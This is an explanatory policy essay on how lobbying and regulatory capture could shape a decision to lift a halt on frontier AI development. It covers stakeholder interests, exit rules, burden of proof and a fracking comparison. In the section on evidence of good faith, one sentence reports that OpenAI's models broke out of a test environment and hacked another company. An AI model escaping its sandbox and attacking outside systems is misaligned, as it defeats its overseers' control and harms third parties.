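# Guarding a decision to lift a halt on frontier AI against industry capture and lobbying

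## What a halt on frontier AI is, who could lift it, and what capture means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2026, politicians and some of those companies' leaders proposed slowing or stopping the work until safety measures catch up. A halt is a binding or agreed stop on training these models, releasing them, or giving people access to them. Unless the halt is permanent, someone must later make a resumption decision, meaning a decision to end all or part of it.

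A decision to lift the halt could be worth a great deal to developers, their investors and the makers of AI chips, and security agencies may want the models for their own reasons. The companies with the most to gain also know the most about the models, so whoever designs the decision process has to hear from them without letting them decide. Failure to do this is usually called regulatory capture, which happens when someone steers a public decision, once or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards that of a particular group.

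### Stops on training, release and access

A stop on training, the long computing run that produces a model, keeps a more capable model from existing. A stop on release is weaker, because the company still has the finished model and can use it, including to help build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. A stop on access withdraws a model that people already use, so it upsets customers from the first day.

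A company under one of these stops may still be free to do everything that stop doesn't cover. "The halt is over" can therefore mean very different things, and anyone judging a decision to resume should first ask which activity has resumed.

As far as the public record goes, no government had ordered a general halt on frontier AI development by early December 2026. Amodei suggested giving the US government a new power to block training or releases. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).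 In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would come much closer to a general halt. It would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that it would also ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Major developers backed a slowdown that month, while policymakers around the world struggled to agree on a response, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026).

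The nearest real case stopped access to two models from one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called its breadth unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

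### What capture means

The theory starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will organise, while a large group whose members each have little at stake mostly will not, even if its total stake is bigger. Suppose, for illustration, that lifting a halt early is worth $10 billion to five companies and does $60 of expected harm to each of 330 million people. The total harm is almost $20 billion, about twice the gain. Yet each company stands to gain $2 billion on average and will hire lobbyists to secure it, while hardly anyone will spend a weekend campaigning to avoid a $60 loss.

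In 1971 George Stigler, another economist, reached the harsher conclusion that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". In his classic case, established firms want strict rules, such as licensing, because they keep newcomers out. Much of the argument about AI still uses "capture" in that sense, and the White House adviser David Sacks probably meant this when he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites both Olson and Stigler to argue against writing any special laws for AI. That advice is of limited use once a halt exists, because leaving the halt in place is also a decision.

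Neither argument explains how an honest-looking agency ends up serving the industry. In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole proposed a mechanism based on private information. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency for information about a firm. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but cannot forge. If disclosure would cost the firm an amount R, the firm will spend up to R to keep the evidence hidden, whether through cash, goodwill or future jobs. Favours transfer value less efficiently than cash, so only a fraction k of that value reaches the official. The official then has a reason to report only if reporting is worth at least k × R. A legislature can reward disclosure, make favours harder to deliver (a smaller k), or make less depend on any one finding (a smaller R). For a halt on frontier AI, R is the value of resuming, which could be enormous.

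*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cites Laffont and Tirole, stresses that capture need not involve corruption, since regulators may defer to firms simply because the firms know more. It also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors, and that many other groups might try to sway a central AI regulator, including schools, health care, finance, lawyers and the media, all of whose livelihoods AI may threaten. So capture could also keep a halt in place longer than the public interest requires.

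In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, they do so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a different policy and agency. A decision to lift the halt with looser safety conditions than the evidence warranted would be weak capture. Officially certifying a dangerous model as safe might be strong capture, since people would then skip precautions they would otherwise take.

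### Persuasion that is not capture

Lobbying is any direct attempt to influence officials or legislators, whether or not the law requires disclosure. Capture is one possible result. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers, working through particular mechanisms. This definition excludes bad decisions that no company pushed for and good decisions that every company pushed for.

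The authors regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, because officials need the technical knowledge. A resumption procedure should encourage developers to hand over their full test results and argue from them that a safeguard works, even if they stand to make a fortune. If a developer withholds the failures, officials will base their decision on a false picture.

The weak point of the definition is "the public interest", because people disagree about what it includes. Wei and colleagues asked their interviewees what AI regulation should be for and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but others included innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. Someone who puts competitiveness first will think that lifting a halt serves the public interest in cases that others would call capture. A written exit rule, which sets the conditions,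 procedure and vote for ending a halt, reduces this disagreement by fixing the goals before anyone knows whom they will favour.

### Two studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked experts which channels companies use to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. In January and February 2024, the lead author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people from civil society groups in the US, the EU and the UK. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees looked at a table of possible channels and said which mattered most at the time.

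Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Thirteen named advocacy, which ranged from formal meetings to salon dinners. Ten named academic capture, where industry money and computing power shape research, nine named the selective release or withholding of information, and only four named donations and gifts. Most of the interviewees who discussed outcomes worried about weak rules or none, and just three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, which is Stigler's classic case. Most also thought that industry had not yet captured US policy. But they were judging the situation in early 2024, when the US had no rules in force for general-purpose AI, and we can infer little from that about a halt with billions at stake.

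*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looks for mechanisms of capture in news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months and, drawing on earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, listed 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in regulated firms), market influence, elusion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team then applied the list to 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, most often in the categories of influence over knowledge and public debate and elusion of law. The most frequent justification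 was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of articles.

The numbers depend heavily on the readers' judgment and on which articles were chosen. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common, and they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. News coverage understates how common lobbying is, because it seldom includes private meetings but does include a chief executive's speech about red tape. The interviews are a better guide to these less public channels, though they rest on what people remembered and were willing to tell.

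Even so, two studies with very different methods both ranked the framing of the debate near the top. One frame, the race argument, bears directly on a halt. It is the claim that a halt must end because a rival company or country will otherwise get ahead. Wei and colleagues heard that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China, and Birhane and colleagues found appeals to the national interest among the most common narratives.

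Neither study can show that any of this changed a decision. Birhane and colleagues say their results are not evidence of correlations or causal effects between the mechanisms and regulatory outcomes. Wei and colleagues collected expert opinion from a non-random sample. Neither team compared decisions made under heavy lobbying with similar decisions made without it, and neither studied the lifting of a halt. The two lists are useful for deciding what to watch, but they can't be used to estimate how much an open channel raises the chance of a bad decision.

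### Who could lift a halt, and how companies can press them

A minister or agency head can act fastest. Lutnick announced the end of the June controls in a post on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But a company then has only one person to win over. It can ask for a private meeting, donate to the governing party or threaten to take its investment elsewhere. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and ministers may also be drawn to that prestige.

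An independent regulator is further from party politics, but it depends heavily on information from the industry. According to a policy brief from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, higher private-sector pay makes it hard for regulators to recruit specialists, and each of the usual remedies has a drawback. Borrowing staff from companies, for example, builds expertise but raises worries about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a public body and the industry it oversees. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected this movement to become as common as in the defence sector, because a single line of law could decide whether a company survives. The Trump administration has also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of frontier AI companies, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. If such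 a body could end a halt, the decision would already be largely in the industry's hands.

An expert panel can judge technical evidence for itself, and the pressure on it comes mostly before it meets, through the choice of members. One interviewee saw few credible leaders on AI policy who had no ties to industry and would not seek a job there after leaving government. A researcher recalled asking a group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large percentage had. Conflict-of-interest rules can screen out the worst cases, but they also shrink the pool of candidates.

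A legislature has the strongest claim to decide for the public, and no company can win it over in one meeting. But its members need campaign money, and few of them can assess a model. Industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and AI companies have retained lobbying firms staffed by former congressional aides. Legislatures are also slow, so it matters a great deal what happens to the halt if they don't decide. Companies must assemble a majority to lift a halt that continues until a vote ends it, but they only have to block a majority for renewal if the halt expires on a set date.

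### Why lifting a halt is unlike ordinary rule-making

Most writing on capture concerns agencies that make and enforce rules over many years. Birhane and colleagues quote a definition under which a captured agency "consistently" adopts the policies the industry favours, and Carpenter and Moss also look for a repeated pattern. A resumption decision happens once, on a known date, so watchdogs have no pattern to notice and interested parties know when to spend their money. A definition that required repetition would not cover capture of this decision.

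The harms of waiting are also much easier to see than the benefits. During a halt, a developer can report the revenue it has lost, customers can describe the tools they are missing, and each new model from a foreign rival makes headlines. The benefit is an accident that did not happen, and nobody can prove that it would have, so a successful halt is hard to tell from an unnecessary one.

Fear of blame may also make officials too cautious about lifting a halt, as critics of drug regulators have long argued it does in drug approval. An official who lifts a halt just before a disaster will take the blame. But the disaster may never happen, or the blame may fall on a successor, whereas the official now in office faces complaints about delay every day.

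The harm from wrongly lifting a halt depends on what has resumed. A government can cut off access to a hosted model again within hours, provided the company still controls it. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, nobody can recall the copies. If training has resumed, a government can order it stopped again, but any model finished in the meantime will still exist, and so will the knowledge of how to build it.

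## Listing who gains from lifting the halt and who gains from keeping it

A company that loses heavily from a stop on access may gain from a stop on training, so a list of interests has to start with what has stopped. For each party, the list then records what it gains or loses per day, which outcome brings that gain, and what access it has to the official, panel or legislature with authority to end the halt. Besides lifting or keeping the halt, the outcomes include a partial or conditional lifting, and a company may most want one that frees its own model but not a competitor's, or one with conditions that few others can meet.

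Someone without a stake should write the first version before the halt begins, then date it and revise it as things change. The entries might look like this:

| Party | Gains if the halt ends early | Gains if the halt continues | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted developer | Sales and its place in the field | Saved training costs, if its competitors have stopped too | Holds the test results and meets officials regularly |
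| Rivals not halted | Little, unless they expect to be next | The halted company's customers and staff | Can offer officials evidence against the halted model |
| Investors and cloud providers | Higher valuations, more computing sold | Gains on any stakes in rivals | Board seats, political donations |
| Chip makers | Orders for new data centres | Very little | Regular contact over export licences |
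| Business users | Better tools, or the return of lost ones | Time to adapt | Trade associations |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Newer models, if the halt covers them | Exclusive use, if the halt exempts them | Already inside government |
| The public | Cheaper services, faster research | Lower risk of a serious accident | Elections, campaign groups |

### Filling in the list

The halted developer's daily loss is easy to exaggerate. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, or about $178 million a day. A stop on access to all its models would put all of that revenue at risk, but the June controls covered only two models. A stop on training would cost the company no sales at first, though the loss would grow as customers left for something better.

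Rivals seem to gain most from a halt that spares them, but the gain may not last. A company that welcomes a halt on a competitor may also be strengthening the case for a halt on itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that after the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities and made OpenAI delay its full rollout.

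Cloud providers earn money whichever developer is ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win the AI race because selling computing power is the quickest route to AI profit. They need someone to keep training and running large models, but it matters less who. By the same logic, chip makers have much more reason to fight a general halt on training than a halt on one customer. A company can also belong in several rows. Google builds its own frontier models, sells computing power and has invested in Anthropic, so a halt on Anthropic alone would both help and hurt it.

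Business users lose the most when access is stopped, and those abroad have little say in the decision. According to a Financial Times story summarised by Kahn, the UK government began assessing the economic and security risks of losing American frontier models, partly because of the June restrictions. Small firms that lose access are less able to complain than large ones, which can do so through trade associations.

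Defence agencies are the hardest entry to get right, because they can have a stake in the decision and help make it. In May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. It had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and in February the president had told federal agencies to suspend use of its technology. This does not show that the dispute influenced the June controls. But a list drawn up that month should have included the dispute, since an agency in a contract dispute with a company may have its own reasons to want the company's models held back.

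### What ten days are worth

The daily figure matters because it determines how much a developer could gain by lobbying to end the halt early. Suppose a halt costs a developer $50 million a day. Ending it ten days early would save the company $500 million, so a $20 million campaign would pay for itself on average if it raised the chance of that outcome by more than four percentage points.

Suppose those ten days add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $3 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, six times the developer's gain. Spread over 300 million people, that is $10 each, which is too little to get many of them to organise, as Olson would have predicted. Even if one person in a thousand gave the full $10 to a group opposing the early lifting, it would raise only $3 million.

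The example leaves out the benefits of resuming ten days sooner, which might be large, and relies on an estimate of the chance of an accident, which nobody can make well. Its main weakness is that the developer faces no organised opponent. If a rival outside the halt picked up $20 million a day of the lost business, ten more days would be worth $200 million to it, and it would have good reason to fund experts who say that the model is dangerous. The public would then have a wealthy ally, but only for as long as the halt benefited the rival.

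### The claim that leading firms want the halt

Most people who worry about lobbying over a halt expect industry money to end it too soon, but critics of the leading developers expect lobbying to prolong it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting startups.

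The accusation returned with more force on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to the company's systems. It warned that AI might become able to design its own successors, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Sacks replied that the company compared its technology to nuclear weapons and warned that it could end humanity, only to "race ahead anyway", according to Outlook Business. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape while it was doing well, according to Fudan University's analysis.

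Two arguments suggest that some AI developers could gain from keeping the halt. The first is that a halt protects whoever is ahead, because the company with the best model keeps its lead if every developer stops training. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported critics' fear that a slowdown would strengthen the frontier companies just as many others were trying to catch up. The second is that a joint stop can be profitable. If two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training (another invented figure), mainly to keep level with each other, both could stop, keep their customers and save the money.

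The other argument applies Stigler's argument about licensing to the rules that come with a slowdown. By December 2026 Amodei was proposing mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

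The argument about costs is more useful for a decision to resume because it applies directly to the conditions for ending the halt. Suppose proving a model safe costs $100 million. That is about 0.15% of a year's revenue for a company earning $65 billion, but half a year's revenue for a startup earning $200 million. If each company could resume once it passed the tests, the richest would resume first.

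### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how a public-spirited cause and a private interest can support the same rule. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly give those politicians money, without the two groups having to meet.

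Yandle thought rules with both kinds of backer were the most likely to pass and to last. The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from startups and free, open models.

The model explains why a policy attracts support, but it can't show that the policy is wrong, since the Baptists may be right about the danger even if somebody is making money from their campaign. Private backers often influence the details of a rule more than whether it exists. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, gives a well-known example. Environmentalists wanted cleaner power stations, and producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States wanted to keep their customers.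 Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 in a way that led regulators to require smoke-cleaning equipment on new coal plants, even those burning low-sulphur coal from the west. This removed much of the western coal's advantage. With an AI halt, the equivalent details are who is exempt, which models the rules cover and what a company must prove to be released from them.

Campaigns to end a halt also have "Baptists", the model's term for sincere supporters. Doctors who want faster drug discovery and officials who sincerely believe the race argument would make a developer's campaign look respectable. The model therefore doesn't predict whether money will go toward lifting a halt or keeping it, and someone still has to look at who gains from the particular halt in force.

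### The reply from those who want a slowdown

Supporters of a slowdown can point first to Anthropic's June essay, in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require an agreement covering well-resourced developers in several countries. Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A company that only wanted to lock in its lead would have little reason to ask for clear terms for ending a pause. But a promise that depends on everyone else moving first requires nothing of the company until they do.

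In August, Amodei answered the charge about startups by saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Kahn reported that many of the rules Anthropic had backed exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer when a rule takes effect, but it weakens over time because what counts as frontier today soon becomes ordinary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Exemptions therefore address Sacks's charge only if someone keeps raising the threshold, including during a long halt.

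The broadest reply was "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asked the US government to back an international project to build technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

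The statement counts somewhat against the theory that leading firms want to freeze the market, because its signers came from companies with very different market positions. They included the chief scientists of Meta and the startup Thinking Machines, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball, who had argued against a central AI regulator in *A Framework*, signed as an OpenAI employee. But Anthropic's staff supplied a little under half of the signatures, and in an early count signers made up about 4% of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also wasn't purely an employee movement, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Most importantly, signing committed nobody to anything, so both someone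 hoping to freeze the market and someone frightened of losing control of AI could have signed.

Support has also come from outside the companies. In a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all the frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work. These lawmakers have no product to protect, but they belong on the list because politicians can win votes by being tough on an unpopular industry.

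### Evidence that would tell the two apart

In September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

By that standard the record is mixed. OpenAI had already paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another company, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Anthropic later pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen reported. Both companies probably gave something up, although outsiders can't easily tell whether a company would have waited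 anyway, for instance because it lacked computing power. But five days after its June call, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The test is also somewhat unfair. A company that sincerely wants everyone to stop may still refuse to stop alone, because it expects a less careful competitor to take its place. Failing Sacks's test is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but a company that makes a real sacrifice to pass it gives better evidence of good faith.

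The kind of limit a company supports may reveal more. A stop that freezes every developer where it stands favours the leading company, while a shared ceiling lets those behind keep working until they reach it. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a ceiling, with shared limits on how capable AI may become and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Asking whether a company would accept a halt without the private benefit also helps. A leading company might agree to let smaller firms catch up, or to pay into a fund that covers their safety testing. If it supports the halt only while newcomers are shut out, the critics have a strong case.

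Some firms may have a more defensive motive. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as Senator Sanders's proposed pause. A company with that motive would support a mild slowdown and oppose a strict one, so officials should compare its responses to the two.

None of this would fully satisfy Sacks, who has acknowledged that Anthropic may be acting from ideology. He still calls its approach a form of capture because it "plays into the hands of the big companies", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). On this view, the relevant evidence is whether new developers keep entering the market during the halt and whether the leaders' share grows. Officials can measure both without judging anyone's sincerity, and should record them from the first day.

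The list should include the critics too. Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House, according to Fortune (2025). That is to his credit, and the list should record it along with any AI investments the firm kept. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies that a halt could hurt.

### How stock listings and shareholdings change the list

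On June 1, 2026, three days before its call for a coordinated slowdown, Anthropic confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Fudan University's analysis suggests that the call may have doubled as marketing, since by reporting how fast Claude was improving, Anthropic also told investors it was ahead. The dates also fit a more innocent reading, because investors at that price are paying largely for models that don't exist yet, and a halt could stop the company from building them. The timing is a reason to examine the company's interests more closely, but it isn't enough to establish what they are.

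A planned stock market listing makes the date of a decision to lift the halt matter more to a company's owners. If the company plans to sell shares in March, lifting the halt in February could be worth far more to them than lifting it in April. The gain can also be much larger than the lost sales. If the end of a halt raised the value of a $965 billion company by just 1%, its owners would gain $9.65 billion, which equals 193 days of losses at the $50 million a day in the invented example. A list that counts only lost revenue may therefore badly understate what investors would spend on a campaign. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a listing removes one deadline, but private investors still want their returns.

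Once a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, its owners include pension funds and ordinary savers, which complicates the public's entry in the list. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. A household with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the whole market would have about $20,000 in those shares, and would lose $1,000 if they fell 5%. Its next statement would show that loss but not the $10 of expected harm from ending the halt too early.

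## Writing the exit rule before the halt begins

The parties will agree on a fair exit rule more easily before the halt begins. Once it begins, everyone on that list can work out what each day of it is worth, and it will be obvious who gains from each proposed clause. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models had no published exit rule, so when the Commerce Secretary withdrew them, outsiders had no written standard for judging whether the new safeguards were good enough.

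A drawback of writing the rule early is that the drafters must set conditions for models nobody has built yet, and a test that looks demanding today may be easy in a year. Someone therefore needs the power to update the tests. But if updating a test takes fewer votes than ending the halt, a developer will lobby for an easier test, so both should require the same number of votes.

### The conditions and who certifies them

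A condition for lifting the halt can be a measurable result, such as a model failing to carry out any cyberattack on a list, or a broad judgment, such as experts agreeing that the model is safe. Anyone can check a measurable result, so lobbyists will try to influence the choice of test, and developers will train their models to pass it. A broad judgment can cover dangers that the drafters never thought of, but lobbyists will try to win over whoever makes it.

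The best-known conditions for ending an AI halt are the broad ones in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). Its signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Lifting the ban would require "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, but the statement does not specify who would certify either condition.

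A survey of researchers could measure consensus, but the result would depend on which researchers it included. Suppose 1,000 researchers answer, and 400 of them work for frontier developers. If 90% of the company researchers and 50% of the others think that resuming is safe, the overall figure is 66%. Without the company researchers, it is 50%. A rival that wanted the halt to continue could also skew the result by funding enough dissenters to prevent a consensus.

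Public buy-in is just as hard to pin down. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cited the organisers' own poll, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The poll measured support for a ban, but it doesn't show what share would have to favour lifting one. Zvi also described an argument over the wording. Dean Ball, who later signed the AI employees' statement, objected mainly to a ban "until proven safe", because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but an official who has to end a legal ban needs the definitions. Zvi himself doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim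 was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which an exit rule based on his view would have to state.

Treaty drafts have a similar gap. In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed restricting the most powerful systems until "experts and policymakers are confident" that developers can build them safely. The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. The draft suggests several conditions for lifting its restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lifting the restrictions would also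 require an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to carry out further development.

The years-long record is the hardest of these to rush, since no amount of lobbying can produce three years of results in one. But the conditions appear only in the report that accompanies the draft treaty. The articles on revision and duration don't mention them, so the governments in charge could lift the restrictions without meeting any of them. Somebody would have to write the conditions into the treaty and name a certifier for each. The likely candidates are all open to pressure:

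| Condition | Possible certifier | How someone could press them |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | A national academy or a survey of researchers | Grants, computing power, jobs, disputes about who counts as an expert |
| Public buy-in | A pollster, a referendum or a legislature | Question wording, advertising, campaign money |
| A record of solved alignment problems | An international technical body | Counting easy problems as successes, threatening its budget |
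| Controls on misuse and proliferation | Security agencies | Offering them early use of the models |
| A monitored global project | The governments taking part | Trade or military concessions |

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence on a new model is inconclusive, as it often will be, the halt continues if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but ends if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

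Suppose an exit rule allows a safeguard to fail at most once in 10,000 attempts, and evaluators try 3,000 times to break it without success. By a standard rule of thumb, when *n* attempts produce no failures of the safeguard, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. The developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show that the safeguard meets the rule. The government can't show that the safeguard violates the rule either, because it has no failures to cite. The result therefore depends on which side carries the burden of proof. Even 30,000 attempts would help only if they resembled what real attackers will do.

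Placing the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to hand over evidence that only it holds, but also tempts it to repeat tests until one comes out well and publish only that one. Placing the burden on the government protects companies from officials who keep a halt going out of habit, but rewards a developer for withholding results or getting the testing agency's budget cut. The developer should carry the burden for frontier AI because it has the model and most of the knowledge about it. The government should then have to respond to the evidence, with reasons, by a deadline.

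A minister who can change the rules can still drop that burden, as fracking in England shows. Fracking releases gas by pumping fluid into shale rock at high pressure. In November 2019, after a magnitude 2.9 earthquake near a fracking site in Lancashire, the British government imposed a moratorium. The industry regulator had found that nobody could yet predict accurately how likely or how strong such earthquakes would be, and ministers promised to keep the moratorium until there was compelling new evidence. In April 2022, with gas prices rising after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government asked the British Geological Survey whether the science had changed.

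The Survey's geologists reported that forecasting large earthquakes was still a scientific challenge, and that Britain had too few fracked wells to learn much from. On September 22, 2022, Liz Truss's government published their review and lifted the moratorium. The business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, treated the lack of data as a reason to drill more wells, and argued that the country's energy needs justified accepting more risk and disturbance. In effect, he moved the burden of proof to opponents of fracking. Truss had also promised that drilling would go ahead only with local support, a condition similar to "public buy-in", but her government never settled how to measure it. She announced her resignation on October 20, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium the following week.

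The energy shortage was real and ministers openly accepted more risk, so this wasn't clearly capture. But a condition about evidence gives little protection when the same politician can judge the evidence and abandon the condition. Publishing the review alongside the decision at least let everyone compare the two. The reversal came five weeks later, before any company had fracked a well, but an AI developer could publish a model's weights on the first day after a halt was lifted.

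### What happens if nobody decides

A halt that lapses on a set date is easier to agree on, since nobody has to accept an open-ended loss, and it can't outlast its purpose because nobody gets around to lifting it. But a set date also means that delay helps those who want to resume. A developer can submit its test results late, dispute the testing method or go to court, and wait for the halt to expire.

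If the halt lasts until someone lifts it, the same developer has a strong incentive to rush the decision. Delay helps those who don't want development to resume, such as a rival outside the halt or an official who fears blame and keeps asking for one more study.

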